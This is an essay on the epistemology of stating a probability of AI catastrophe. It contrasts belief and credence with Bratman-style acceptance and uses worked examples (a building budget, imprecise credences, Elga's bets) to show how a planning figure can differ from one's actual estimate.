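# Accepting a working probability of AI catastrophe without believing it

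## Belief, credence and acceptance

A working probability of AI catastrophe is a figure that someone uses when making plans about AI, whether or not it matches how likely they think the catastrophe is. "AI catastrophe" means that AI causes human extinction or an equally lasting loss of human control over the future. For example, an engineer choosing between two jobs might answer "I plan on 10%" when a friend asks how likely she thinks such a catastrophe is.

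She may be reporting a degree of belief, having looked at the arguments and concluded that the chance is one in ten. Or she may be reporting a decision. Perhaps she can't narrow her view down further than "somewhere between 3% and 40%" (philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence), and she has settled on 10% because she needs a figure to compare the two jobs. She would use the same words in either case, but different things should lead her to revise the figure. If she believes the 10%, a good new argument about AI should change it and a new mortgage should not. If she adopted it for planning, the mortgage might be a good reason to plan on a different figure, because a wrong guess would now do her more harm.

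P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe. Published figures range from under 1% to over 95%. They differ partly because people have different events or deadlines in mind, and much of the rest of the variation is presumably real disagreement. A list of these figures can also mix estimates with planning figures, and a reader can't tell which is which from the percentage alone.

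### Belief and credence

In the philosophers' sense, a person believes something whenever they take it to be true. The everyday word often implies something more, such as the doubt in "I believe so." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives examples such as having a head, or there being a coffee mug on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking or wondering about it.

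Credence is the degree to which a person believes a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true), with 0.5 meaning it seems equally likely to be true or false. These numbers are usually defined through betting. A person's credence in a claim is the most they would pay (or, on some versions, should pay) for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket on its being open, so their credence is 0.75. A bet on human extinction can only be a thought experiment, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

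A high credence is not quite the same as a belief. A woman with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still not believe it, because she regards the matter as open until the draw. Yet she simply believes that her son is at school, although if pressed she would put her credence in that well below 0.9999. So an engineer with a credence of 0.05 in AI catastrophe need not believe that there won't be one.

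Evidence is supposed to settle both belief and credence. On this traditional view, as Soter (2025) describes it in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, only information bearing on whether a claim is true can be a reason to believe it. It doesn't count as a reason that believing the claim would be convenient, kind or prudent.

### The building project

But plans often rest on things the planner does not believe. Michael Bratman, a Stanford philosopher known for his work on intention and planning, began his account of acceptance with this observation. In his sense of the word, a person accepts a claim when they take it for granted in a given context, meaning a particular decision or inquiry, for reasons that may be practical. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that an account of how people reason about what to do needs both belief and acceptance.

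One of his examples concerns a man with a large construction project due to start next month. (The cognitive scientist Fabio Paglieri, who criticises the idea in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes the example in full.) The man must decide now whether to build the whole thing at once or in two separate parts, and he isn't sure he has the money to do it all. The carpenter, the plumber and the other subcontractors can each give him only a range of possible costs. To be cautious, he takes it for granted that each cost will fall at the top of its range, and on that basis he works out whether he can afford the whole job. If somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to the closer guess, he would reason differently.

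Suppose the carpenter's range is $20,000 to $30,000, the plumber's is $10,000 to $16,000, the electrician's is $8,000 to $14,000, and the owner has $55,000. The top estimates add up to $60,000, which he can't cover, so he splits the project. The midpoints add up to $49,000, and if costs usually land near the middle, that is roughly the figure he would give in the bet. Suppose also that each subcontractor has a one in ten chance of coming in at the very top, independently of the others. Then the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. The owner is planning on a premise he is almost sure is false, but this is sensible, because running out of money partway through the whole job would leave him with half a house and a debt, while splitting it needlessly would take some extra weeks and mean paying for a second round of deliveries.

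The owner accepts a number. For one decision, he uses it in place of the figure he would bet on, without losing track of that figure. The engineer may be doing the same, except that her number is a probability rather than a sum of money, which brings its own complications.

### Bratman's four contrasts

Bratman drew four contrasts between belief and acceptance. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) lists them together and then uses them for a theory of decisions under uncertainty. The building project illustrates all four.

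Belief does not vary with context, but what a person accepts reasonably can. The owner has the same opinion about the total cost throughout, even though he accepts a figure of $60,000 when doing his budget and $49,000 when the bet comes up.

Belief also aims at truth, in that a person forming a belief is trying to get the matter right. If the final bill is $58,000, the owner's guess of $49,000 was wrong, as he would admit. But if the bill is $50,000, it would be odd to call his budget of $60,000 a mistake, because he chose it to keep himself from starting something he couldn't finish, not to forecast the bill. Considerations of that sort can properly bear on what a person accepts, even though they aren't evidence of what the plumber will charge.

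Acceptance is also more voluntary than belief. The owner could not decide to believe that the job will cost $60,000, even if someone paid him to, but he can decide to plan on it. This freedom has limits. Lennertz points out that in most situations nobody could accept that gravity doesn't apply to them, because nobody could reason and act as if that were true.

Finally, belief and acceptance differ in whether they must be consistent across contexts. A person who believes two things should be able to believe both together as part of one consistent picture, which Bratman calls an ideal of agglomeration. What a person accepts in different contexts need not combine in this way, so the owner who budgets on $60,000 and bets on $49,000 has not contradicted himself. Within a single context, though, he does have to be consistent. Lennertz compares this to a student who uses Newton's laws in a mechanics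 class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one, every day, without being irrational. If she switched between them in the middle of one problem, she would make no progress.

On Bratman's account of belief and acceptance, which Lennertz (2025) quotes in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, beliefs supply a default background for deliberation. For a particular decision, a person can adjust that background by adding claims they don't believe or setting aside claims they do. In Bratman's example, someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is steady, but a fall would be so bad that they don't take its steadiness for granted until they have checked. In the same way, a person could have a definite credence in AI catastrophe and decline to plan on it.

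Most of the adjusted background still comes from belief. Planning on the top of each range makes sense for the owner only because he believes that the subcontractors quoted honest ranges and that an overrun would ruin him. This is part of what Pascal Engel means when he argues, in *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, that acceptance differs from belief but depends on it.

### The lawyer and the accused friend

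Two further examples recur throughout this literature, and both involve accepting a claim with no probability attached. In one, a lawyer accepts for professional purposes that her client is not guilty, although she does not believe it. Soter describes her as committed to a policy of reasoning and acting on the basis of the client's innocence. She therefore reasons that someone else took the money and looks for evidence of who did. Her private opinion of him is still based on the evidence, and it may well guide her if he asks her for a personal loan.

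Bratman gives the example of a close friend accused of a terrible crime. The evidence against him is strong, but he insists that he is innocent. Someone planning a dinner party might, out of loyalty, take the friend's innocence for granted and invite him as usual. Yet the same person, sitting on the jury, may well think that friendship is no reason to take his innocence for granted. The person has the same evidence and opinion in both cases, but the decisions are different, and different reasons properly count in each.

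Some philosophers, including Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud, hold that friendship can call for believing in a friend against the evidence. Soter answers that what we owe our friends in such cases is acceptance, which she compares to holding down anger: the person is still angry but keeps it out of their voice and their next remark. Someone who accepts that a friend did not cheat in an exam has to stop themselves from drawing the usual conclusions (her grade will suffer, she may do it again) and from dwelling on the last time she was caught. This takes effort for as long as the contrary belief lasts. Soter supports this mechanism by analogy with well-studied ways of regulating emotion, so it is best treated as a plausible proposal. If she is right, a person who plans on a figure they don't believe can expect their real opinion to influence the planning again whenever they stop paying attention.

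Paglieri thinks that none of these cases requires a separate attitude. The owner believes that an overrun is unlikely but possible, and that it would ruin him. These beliefs, together with his wish to avoid ruin, are enough to explain why he splits the project. The friend's host has one belief about the crime and two aims, to be loyal at dinner and to reach a true verdict in court.

Paglieri's explanation of what people do is hard to fault. A patient owner could list every possible total with its probability, weigh the losses, and arrive at the split without assuming $60,000. But this owner did assume it, since he wrote it in his budget and reasoned from it. Paglieri's explanation shows why writing the figure down was sensible, but it does not make the figure an estimate. Paglieri himself keeps the word "acceptance" for a disposition to act on a claim only when certain conditions hold, such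 as a risk of bankruptcy. The disagreement is therefore about how many kinds of attitude to count, and on either view, understanding the $60,000 requires asking what the owner was using it for.

### Cohen's premises and Stalnaker's wider use

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, published his own version of the distinction in 1989. Gilbert and Pilchman give his later definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about it. To accept it is to have "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, which means including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a given context, whether or not it feels true.

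The part about feeling has held up poorly. Leslie Stevenson objected that a bereaved person may feel that their spouse is in the house while knowing that the spouse is dead, and it would be strange to call that feeling a belief. The part about premises doesn't depend on it, and is a helpful way to think about a planning figure. The engineer's 10% is a premise in her calculation. Acceptance is more settled for Cohen than for Bratman. Cohen meant a policy, which he distinguished from using a premise on a single occasion, while acceptance in Bratman's sense can last only an afternoon. Cohen also thought that organisations accept premises but have no beliefs, since they have no feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman doubt that this rules out group belief, but it is easy to grant that organisations accept premises, since a committee can vote to adopt a planning figure that matches no member's credence.

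Robert Stalnaker introduced "acceptance" as a technical term even earlier, in 1984, and used it much more broadly. For him, to accept a claim is to treat it as true in some way and to ignore, at least for the moment, the possibility that it is false. Presuming, postulating, assuming and supposing all count, and so does believing. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) extends the term to imagining. This broad use is legitimate, but it doesn't help with the engineer. If belief is one kind of acceptance, she accepts the 10% on either reading of her answer, so the term doesn't distinguish the two readings. Bratman's narrower sense does, and it also allows for the ladder case, in which someone believes something without accepting it.

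### Supposing, pretending and lying

Bratman distinguished acceptance from mere supposition or pretence. Accepting something includes being ready to act on it, as the owner of the building project does by signing a contract for half a house. A mathematician may suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction, but nothing she does outside the proof depends on it.

Lennertz reports Bratman's point that a person who accepts a claim reasons on the assumption that it is true, as well as behaving as if it were. Someone who is pretending behaves as if the claim were true but doesn't reason from it. A poker player who bluffs, for example, bets as though his cards were strong, but works out how much to bet from the fact that they are weak.

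A liar asserts something she disbelieves so that somebody else will believe it. The owner can plan on $60,000 without telling anyone, and if he tells the plumber "I'm budgeting for $60,000", he is telling the truth. But it would be false to tell his wife that he expects the job to cost $60,000. Likewise, the engineer, with a credence of 3%, can honestly say "I plan on 10%" but not "I think it's 10%".

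### Five kinds of practical reason

Bratman grouped the practical reasons for accepting something into five kinds, which Paglieri lists. Only some of the examples below are Bratman's.

1. Simpler reasoning: someone working out where a water balloon will land can use Newton's laws, though she believes that Einstein's are nearer the truth, because the sums are easier and the answer comes out the same.
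2. Unequal costs of error: when one mistake would be far worse than the opposite one, a person can plan as if the costly possibility were the real one, as the owner does with his subcontractors.
3. Social cooperation: people who have to plan together may need a common premise, and a member of the group can go along with it without being persuaded of it.
4. Special relations to others: loyalty to a friend can be a reason to take his innocence for granted when drawing up a guest list.
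5. Preconditions of planning: some assumptions have to be in place before a person can plan at all, as with Bratman's soldier, who doubts that he will survive the day and still has to plan it.

Bratman conceded that cases of simplification do not by themselves prove that acceptance differs from belief. The balloon thrower may just believe that Newton's laws are accurate enough for balloons. Cases in which accepting a claim leads to a different decision, such as the building project, are stronger evidence.

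When more than one of these reasons applies, they may favour different figures. If the owner has a business partner who will go ahead only on the midpoint total, he has to choose between budgeting $49,000 to get the partner's agreement and budgeting $60,000 to protect himself against an overrun.

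## What it means to accept a probability

A building owner who accepts a cost estimate can later compare it with the final invoice to see how far off it was. An engineer who plans on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe can't check her figure this way. The catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show whether 10% was correct. So it is less obvious what she is taking for granted.

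Suppose from here on that a planner's actual credence in an AI catastrophe over the next thirty years is the range from 3% to 40%, and that she uses 10% when she makes plans.

### Credences that are ranges

Some evidence supports an exact credence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga (2010) gives the example of a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses. Anyone who knows this should be very close to 83% confident that the next toss will land heads. Even very thin evidence can be enough. Hardly anyone knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly about right. But if a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, it is less clear how confident a passer-by should be that the next item will be toothpaste. There are no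 statistics on such bags, and 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. It is natural to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%.

AI catastrophe is more like the bag than the coin, since nobody has a run of earlier cases to count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have an exact credence and together cover the whole range. The most relaxed member of the planner's committee is at 3% and the most worried is at 40%. Each member updates on new evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, so an imprecise credence responds to evidence just as an exact one does. For example, a safety test result that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move the member at 3% to about 6% and the member at 40% to about 57%.

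A rough test of whether someone's credence is really a range is whether a slightly lower price settles her indecision about a bet. Suppose the planner is offered a bet she could live to collect on, such as a ticket that pays $100 if a certain bill becomes law, and her credence that it will also runs from 3% to 40%. She would buy the ticket for $2 and refuse it at $45. At $20 she doesn't know what to do, and she still doesn't know at $19, whereas someone whose credence was exactly 20% would buy at $19.

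A person can also have a fairly exact opinion but have trouble identifying it. If the planner were in that position, her 10% might be a guess at what she already thinks, and so an attempt to report a belief. The interesting case is the one where she has no exact opinion to identify.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would never have a credence of this kind, because no good rule connects it to action. In his argument, a man whose credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80% knows that he will be offered two bets in a row, and that he will learn nothing about the weather in between. The man cares only about money.

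- Bet A: he loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: he wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets brings in $5 whether or not it rains, so it would be silly to refuse both. Someone with an exact credence will always find at least one bet worth taking, because Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But the man with the range could use 80% when he considers Bet A, for an expected loss of $5, and 10% when he considers Bet B, for an expected loss of $7.50. He would then have a reasonable ground for refusing each bet, but by refusing both he would miss out on a guaranteed $5.

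Elga considers rules that might prevent this. Under one, the man always uses the midpoint of his range, 45%. But then he must value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and if his evidence is too vague to fix a credence, it is odd that it should fix an exact price. Under another, acting narrows his range, so refusing Bet A leaves him at 60% to 80% and he goes on to take Bet B. But then putting on a raincoat would make him confident of rain, although his choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Under a third, refusing Bet A commits him to taking Bet B. But Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered him Bet A, and money is all he cares about.

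This argument still matters to people who plan around large risks. Vasco Grilo linked to the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 and agreed with its conclusion. He was therefore not worried by an argument that altruists have no impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other, since that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

The rain bets would not expose a problem with the planner's range, because Bet A is a good bet at every figure from 3% to 40%. Elga notes, though, that some pair of bets will expose the problem for any range, and the planner's pair needn't involve a bookmaker. Say she has a bonus to spend or save, and an AI safety project has asked her to volunteer on Saturdays for a year. Spending the bonus now is worth 20 points to her. Locking it away for thirty years is worth 30 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is. She loses 6 points by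 giving up her Saturdays. The project's small chance of helping to avert a catastrophe is worth 100 if one is otherwise coming and nothing if not.

Each decision has a break-even probability, above which the action is worth taking. Spending the bonus now makes sense if the probability of catastrophe is above one in three, and volunteering makes sense if it is above 6%. Both figures lie inside her range. On Monday, with 40% in mind, she spends the bonus, and on Tuesday, with 3% in mind, she turns the project down. That leaves her with 20 points whether or not there is a catastrophe. Saving the money and volunteering would have given her 24 points without a catastrophe and 94 with one.

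She avoids this problem by planning on 10%. Saving is then worth 27 against 20, and volunteering has an expected gain of 10 against a loss of 6, so she does both.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that one rule lets a person keep a range of probabilities and still escape his argument. Under this rule, a person judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range, taking into account the choices that will follow. The planner would see on Monday that if she saves she will go on to volunteer, and she would end up doing both. Oddly, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reject Elga's premise and hold that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets. They also point out that a similar argument would prove that no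 two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

These replies are good enough that the planner need not reduce her opinion to one number. But she needs something besides the range if she wants her decisions to be consistent with each other.

### Identifying with a figure

Sarah Moss suggested in 2015 that the missing piece is a further fact about the person's state of mind. As Lennertz describes her view, someone with an imprecise credence acts on one exact credence within the range, the one they "identify with" at the time. They can later identify with a different one without any new evidence.

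Moss gives the example of a woman whose elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. A psychologist will soon recommend one or the other. After agonising, the woman concludes that her mother would probably be happier with her. A friend then offers her 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and she refuses because her mother would use the buses. The next morning she has second thoughts, although she has learned nothing new. Another friend offers her six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and she refuses again because she now expects to be flying out for visits. Together, the two trades would have left her one ticket better off. Moss thinks the woman has done nothing irrational, because people do change their minds like this. The man with the rain bets is different because he has only a moment between offers, and a real change of mind usually takes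 more time and some effort.

Moss said little about what identifying with a credence is. Lennertz argues that it is acceptance, so identifying with a credence of 0.1 in a claim means accepting that the claim's probability is 10%. Moss needs identification to have the features that Bratman gave acceptance, such as varying with context and responding to practical reasons.

This helps answer the objection that if the planner acts on 10% all week, she surely just has a credence of 10%. Moss met a similar objection by denying any real difference between having the precise credence and identifying with it. Lennertz thinks there is a difference: when the planner starts using 10%, something in her mind changes, but her estimate of the danger doesn't. If a friend asks for her estimate, she should still say "somewhere between 3% and 40%".

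Lennertz then proposes a general norm: a person may act in accordance with what they rationally accept, and may not act otherwise. It covers the lawyer and the physics student as well as the planner, so imprecise credences need no special rule. The word "rationally" matters because a person could perhaps accept some things they shouldn't. His example is someone who keeps switching between 10% and 80% while making one decision, which defeats the purpose of accepting anything. He doesn't offer a full theory of when accepting is rational. Under his norm, the planner should therefore save and volunteer once she has good reason to accept 10%, but the norm gives her no reason to accept 10% rather than 5%, at which she would save the bonus and keep her Saturdays free.

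It is hard to say what counts as one decision. Lennertz holds that a person must stick to one probability within a context, and that how much time passes makes no difference. He uses this to explain a well-known pattern of choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both preferences, since it would have to be below a third for one choice and above a third for the other. Lennertz replies that the two choices are different contexts, because the same dislike of unknown odds leads a person to assume few blue marbles in one and many in the other.

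But the planner could say the same. Caution about her bonus leads her to assume a high probability of catastrophe, since the future she would save for may not come, and caution about her Saturdays leads her to assume a low one. If that makes them separate contexts, she may use 40% on Monday and 3% on Tuesday, and she will again lose whatever happens. Ellsberg's choosers face no such certain loss. It would be safer to say that decisions belong to the same context whenever using different probabilities for them could leave a person worse off no matter what happens.

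### What exactly she accepts

"Accepting that the probability is 10%" can mean three things, and Lennertz is happy with any of them.

On the plainest reading, the planner fully accepts a claim about a probability. Many philosophers doubt that there are such claims. If "the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%" were a statement of fact, something would have to make it true, and the statement isn't about how often such catastrophes have happened.

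On another reading, she accepts an ordinary claim, that there will be an AI catastrophe, but only to degree 0.1, much as a person can believe something to degree 0.1. The claim itself contains no probability. Lennertz suggests calling this attitude an "okay". It conflicts with the views of several earlier writers, including Cohen, who held that a person either adopts a premise or doesn't. Lennertz replies that they should have compared acceptance with belief, which may well be all-or-nothing too. If credence can exist alongside belief as the attitude that comes in degrees, then a graded attitude can exist alongside acceptance.

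The remaining reading follows Moss's later work, in which a thought can have probabilistic content that isn't a statement of fact. On this reading, the planner accepts a thought of that kind.

Her arithmetic is the same on all three readings. Where the sum calls for the probability of catastrophe, she writes 0.1.

### Figures outside the range

Moss's rule allows only figures within a person's range. Lennertz agrees that going outside the range is usually irrational. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%, for example, should not normally plan as if it were 1%. But Lennertz describes three cases in which going outside the range is reasonable.

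In one example, a man has lost his keys and thinks there is a 1% to 5% chance that they are in his office. His partner won't help him look unless he accepts that the chance is 25%. If he needs the help, he can sensibly agree, and then search the office as he would if he thought the chance was 25%.

In another case, a hiker is deciding whether to carry a heavy umbrella all day. Her weather models give a chance of rain between 51.073% and 54.924%, which she rounds to 50% because that simplifies the calculation and leads to the same decision.

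In the third case, a fan knows that the evidence makes it either 99% or 1% likely that his team won last night, but he can't work out which. He will get $100 for guessing the result correctly, and for $20 he can first phone a friend who knows it. Phoning seems sensible, but it isn't the best choice at either probability. At 99% he should guess that they won, and at 1% that they lost, for an expected $99 in each case, while phoning leaves him with $80. Phoning is best only if he uses a probability somewhere in the middle, such as 50%, where a guess is worth $50. He is sure that the evidence doesn't support 50%, but he may reasonably act on that figure anyway.

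The range of probabilities a person considers reasonable for AI catastrophe can have a gap in the middle. She might think that the main argument for catastrophe is either almost sound or badly confused, and be unable to tell which. She would then think the evidence could not support a middling figure, but accepting one would give her a reason to pay for more research before committing herself. The planner's range has no gap, so her most likely reason for accepting a figure outside it is to work with others. If her colleagues have built a shared plan around 50%, she can work within that plan, provided she remembers that the figure is theirs.

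### Accepting a probability and accepting an outcome

Bratman's soldier accepts an outcome, that he will live through the day. The planner could also accept an outcome, that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't. Either premise would lead her to reason quite differently from someone who accepts a 10% probability of catastrophe.

In the chapter *Belief*, Brian Weatherson (2024) illustrates the difference with two baseball fans. Each can choose one of two free tickets. One pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year, and the other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the $60 ticket can't do worse and takes it. Mack wonders whether they might have won in 2005 instead. He decides that 2004 is very likely right, so the $60 ticket is probably better, and he takes it too. They choose the same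 ticket, but only Mack considers the possibility that the Red Sox didn't win in 2004.

Weatherson writes about belief, but acceptance works the same way here. When the planner accepts a probability, she keeps both outcomes in her calculation and gives each a weight, instead of dropping one as she would if she accepted the other. This makes a visible difference in her two decisions.

| What she takes for granted | The bonus | The Saturdays |
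|---|---|---|
| There will be no catastrophe | Save it (30 against 20) | Decline (a cost of 6 for nothing) |
| A catastrophe is on its way | Spend it (20 against 0) | Volunteer (100 for a cost of 6) |
| The chance of catastrophe is 10% | Save it (27 against 20) | Volunteer (10 for a cost of 6) |

At a 10% probability of catastrophe, it is consistent for her to both save and volunteer. She would not do both if she took either outcome for granted. People sometimes find the combination suspicious in others, and ask how someone who worries about AI catastrophe can be paying into a pension. Taking catastrophe for granted has a further danger, because if she also assumes that nothing can stop it, she no longer has a reason to volunteer.

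Accepting an outcome is still useful. When the planner books a dental appointment for the spring, she assumes there will be dentists, just as the soldier assumes he will be there for his afternoon patrol. Taking into account a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over thirty years would not change the booking.

### Does acceptance add anything?

Paglieri's objection to Bratman's examples also applies to the planner. Perhaps her beliefs about what is possible, together with her goals, already explain what she does. Saying that she accepts a probability would then be at best a shorthand, and not a very useful one.

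He is right about a person with an exact credence and clear values. If the planner's credence were exactly 3%, volunteering would bring an expected benefit of 3 points and require a sacrifice of 6, so she should decline. Now suppose she decides to plan on 10% because a catastrophe would be so terrible. At 10% the project looks worth doing. But the 100 points already account for how terrible a catastrophe would be, so by raising the probability as well she counts it twice. If 100 is too low, she should raise that number instead. And if the project required a sacrifice of only 2 points, her real credence of 3% would be reason enough to volunteer. Many people who work on AI risk may likewise have no need of a working probability, because a small credence and a large stake are reason enough for them to act.

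Paglieri's explanation is less complete when the credence is a range. The planner's beliefs and goals, as described, do not settle whether she should volunteer, because the answer is no at 3% and yes at 40%. He could add that she is cautious by temperament and judges each plan by its worst expected value, the rule that Elga conceded. That would explain a decision without any working number, so a range does not prove that she must accept a figure. But it would not describe this planner, who wrote down 10% and multiplied by it.

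The planner may also have good reason to prefer her own method when time is short. To use the cautious rule safely, she has to compare whole plans, because applying it to the bonus and the Saturdays one at a time leads her to spend the money and refuse the project. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible plans. With a single figure and values that add up, she can make the ten decisions separately and they will still be consistent. Paglieri can fairly say that she believes this saves time and that she wants to save time. That explains why she adopted the 10%, but the 10% is neither one of her goals nor her degree of belief, and her reasoning makes no sense without it. The hiker's umbrella is easier for him to explain because the hiker can believe that 50% is near enough. The planner can't believe that about 10%, because a true figure of 5% would change her answer on the project.

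Acceptance is most clearly useful in joint planning. Three trustees of a charity have credences of 2%, 5% and 30%, and they agree to base the budget on 10%. Paglieri says that his analysis of other cases also applies to social cooperation, though for reasons of space he doesn't work through an example. The analysis does explain why each trustee agreed, because each wants a budget and believes that there won't be one without a common figure. But the trustees then derive the budget from a premise that none of them believes, and an account of how they reached the budget has to mention that premise.

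Paglieri himself uses "acceptance" for a disposition to act on a claim under certain conditions, which allows for this. He challenges anyone to find an acceptance that has no conditions and isn't simply a belief. The planner's 10% is not a counterexample, because she is disposed to use it when deciding what to do with her money and free time, but not when a friend asks her how likely a catastrophe is. On Paglieri's account, someone who writes only "10%" in her notes has left out the decisions the number is for, which are part of what she accepts.

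## Finding out whether a stated figure is a belief or a working number

The planner knows which decisions her 10% is for. Someone who only hears her say "10%" does not, and has to ask. Five questions are worth putting to her, in this order:

1. Which event do you mean, and by what date?
2. Would you give the same figure in a bet or a scored forecast?
3. What evidence would change it, and has it ever changed?
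4. Do you use it in other decisions?
5. Did you choose it so as to err on one side?

No single answer is decisive, because a careful planner and a careful believer will often give the same one.

### The event and the date

*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how much a stated probability depends on the event it refers to. Alexander defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now put into safety, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%. If those AIs leave humanity alive, he sees a further 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, perhaps in the service of an abhorrent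 regime.

If we assume that AIs which want to eliminate humanity would succeed, his probability of one disaster or the other, once AI passes the point of no return, is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. He has one set of opinions about several different events, so a journalist could truthfully attribute 20%, 44% or 50% to him. A reader who saw all three might wrongly conclude that he picks a number to suit the occasion.

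A precise answer to this question does not show that the figure is a belief, because the planner needs a definition too. She can't weigh a thirty-year savings plan against a catastrophe with no date. A vague answer is more informative. If a speaker can't say whether "doom" includes a permanent AI dictatorship, she may just mean that she is worried, since she has no credence in anything very definite and her number wouldn't be much use in a calculation.

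### Bets and scored forecasts

Asking what someone would bet is usually a good way to tell whether a figure they state is a belief or a working number. Bratman's building owner, for example, budgets $60,000 but would bet that the total will be lower. The test works poorly for human extinction, because no one would survive to collect on a bet that it will happen.

Scored forecasts have the same problem. Under the Brier score, a common rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 3% gets the lowest expected penalty by forecasting 3%, so the rule normally rewards honesty. But nobody will read the scores after an extinction, so in every future where someone does read them, the outcome was 0 and the best forecast would have been 0%.

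One solution is to reverse the payments. A doubter pays the speaker $100 today, and she pays back a larger sum on an agreed date if people are still around. Ignoring interest, a speaker with credence *p* in extinction before that date breaks even by promising 100/(1 − *p*) dollars. That is $103 at 3%, $111 at 10% and $1,000 at 90%. The method could therefore identify a near-certain pessimist. But over fourteen years, the difference between $103 and $111 is only about half a percentage point of interest a year, so whether she takes such a deal probably depends more on how much she needs the money than on her opinion of AI.

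Asking about nearer events works better. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that an AI accident will kill at least a thousand people before 2030 at 20%. If such an accident happens, she would raise the 10% to 26%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 6%. These answers are consistent with her 10%, since 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.10. In 2030 anyone can score her 20% forecast, and she has committed herself to changing the 10% either way.

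Alexander makes forecasts of this kind. He gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, some AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as terrorism did after the September 11 attacks. He also gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. People will be alive to check these forecasts, though they will disagree about whether the events have happened.

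The listener should ask for the parts before the total, or the speaker may choose parts that come to 10%. If they come to 4% instead, her 10% may not reflect her opinion of the risk. The mismatch may also be a slip, since few people's probabilities are consistent. A good record of forecasting accidents before 2030 would be little evidence for the 26% and the 6%, which are harder judgements that nobody can score directly.

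Some speakers will decline to name a betting figure. If they are undecided about a bet on some nearer event and stay undecided when the price drops slightly, their credence in that event is probably a range, and any single figure they use for it is likely to be a working number.

### What would change the figure

If the planner says she would drop her 10% as soon as her fellow trustees agreed on 5%, the 10% is a working number. She should still take evidence into account, because she normally picks a working number from within her range, and evidence moves the range.

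It helps to ask the planner how far a specific piece of evidence would move her. If a safety test result is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, a person whose credence is exactly 10% should raise it to about 18%. The result would also raise both ends of the planner's range, but she could keep using 10% because it would still be within that range.

A figure's history is harder to interpret. Someone who has said 5% since 2020, through one new AI model after another, may still believe it, because they may have expected that much progress. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that when a new model came out, many people who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried. This made sense if the model surprised them, but anyone who already expected AI to improve that much should have been worried in advance.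 Carlsmith had seen the same thing in himself. For years he found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but the danger felt abstract.

Carlsmith was relying on the probability rule that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If someone at 1% thinks she is 60% likely to be at 2% one day, her average later credence is at least 1.2%, so she should already be above 1%. In general, nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold.

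Within those limits, a person can reasonably expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. The speaker with the accident forecast thinks it 80% likely that her estimate will fall from 10% to 6%. But she can't reasonably stay at 10% after learning in 2030 whether the accident happened. If she does, the 10% may be a working number, or it may equally be a neglected belief that she formed years ago and repeats when asked, without having applied the news to it.

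Some people's figure never moves because they foresaw everything that happened, so it helps to ask what they expected. If someone admits that this year's models astonished her, foresight can't explain why her figure stayed the same.

In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Grace Helton argues that a mental state is a belief only if the person who holds it is psychologically capable of rationally revising it in response to strong contrary evidence. But someone can have this capacity and still not revise a belief, because she isn't attending to it or has strong feelings about it. People often avoid thinking about AI catastrophe and rarely feel neutral about it. A fairer test is to go through the figure and the evidence with the speaker when she is calm, and see whether she changes her mind.

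Helton also requires that a rational revision respond to the evidence and go in the right direction. If someone's figure falls from 20% to 5% in the month he joins an AI company, he may have learned something reassuring there, or he may have found 20% uncomfortable.

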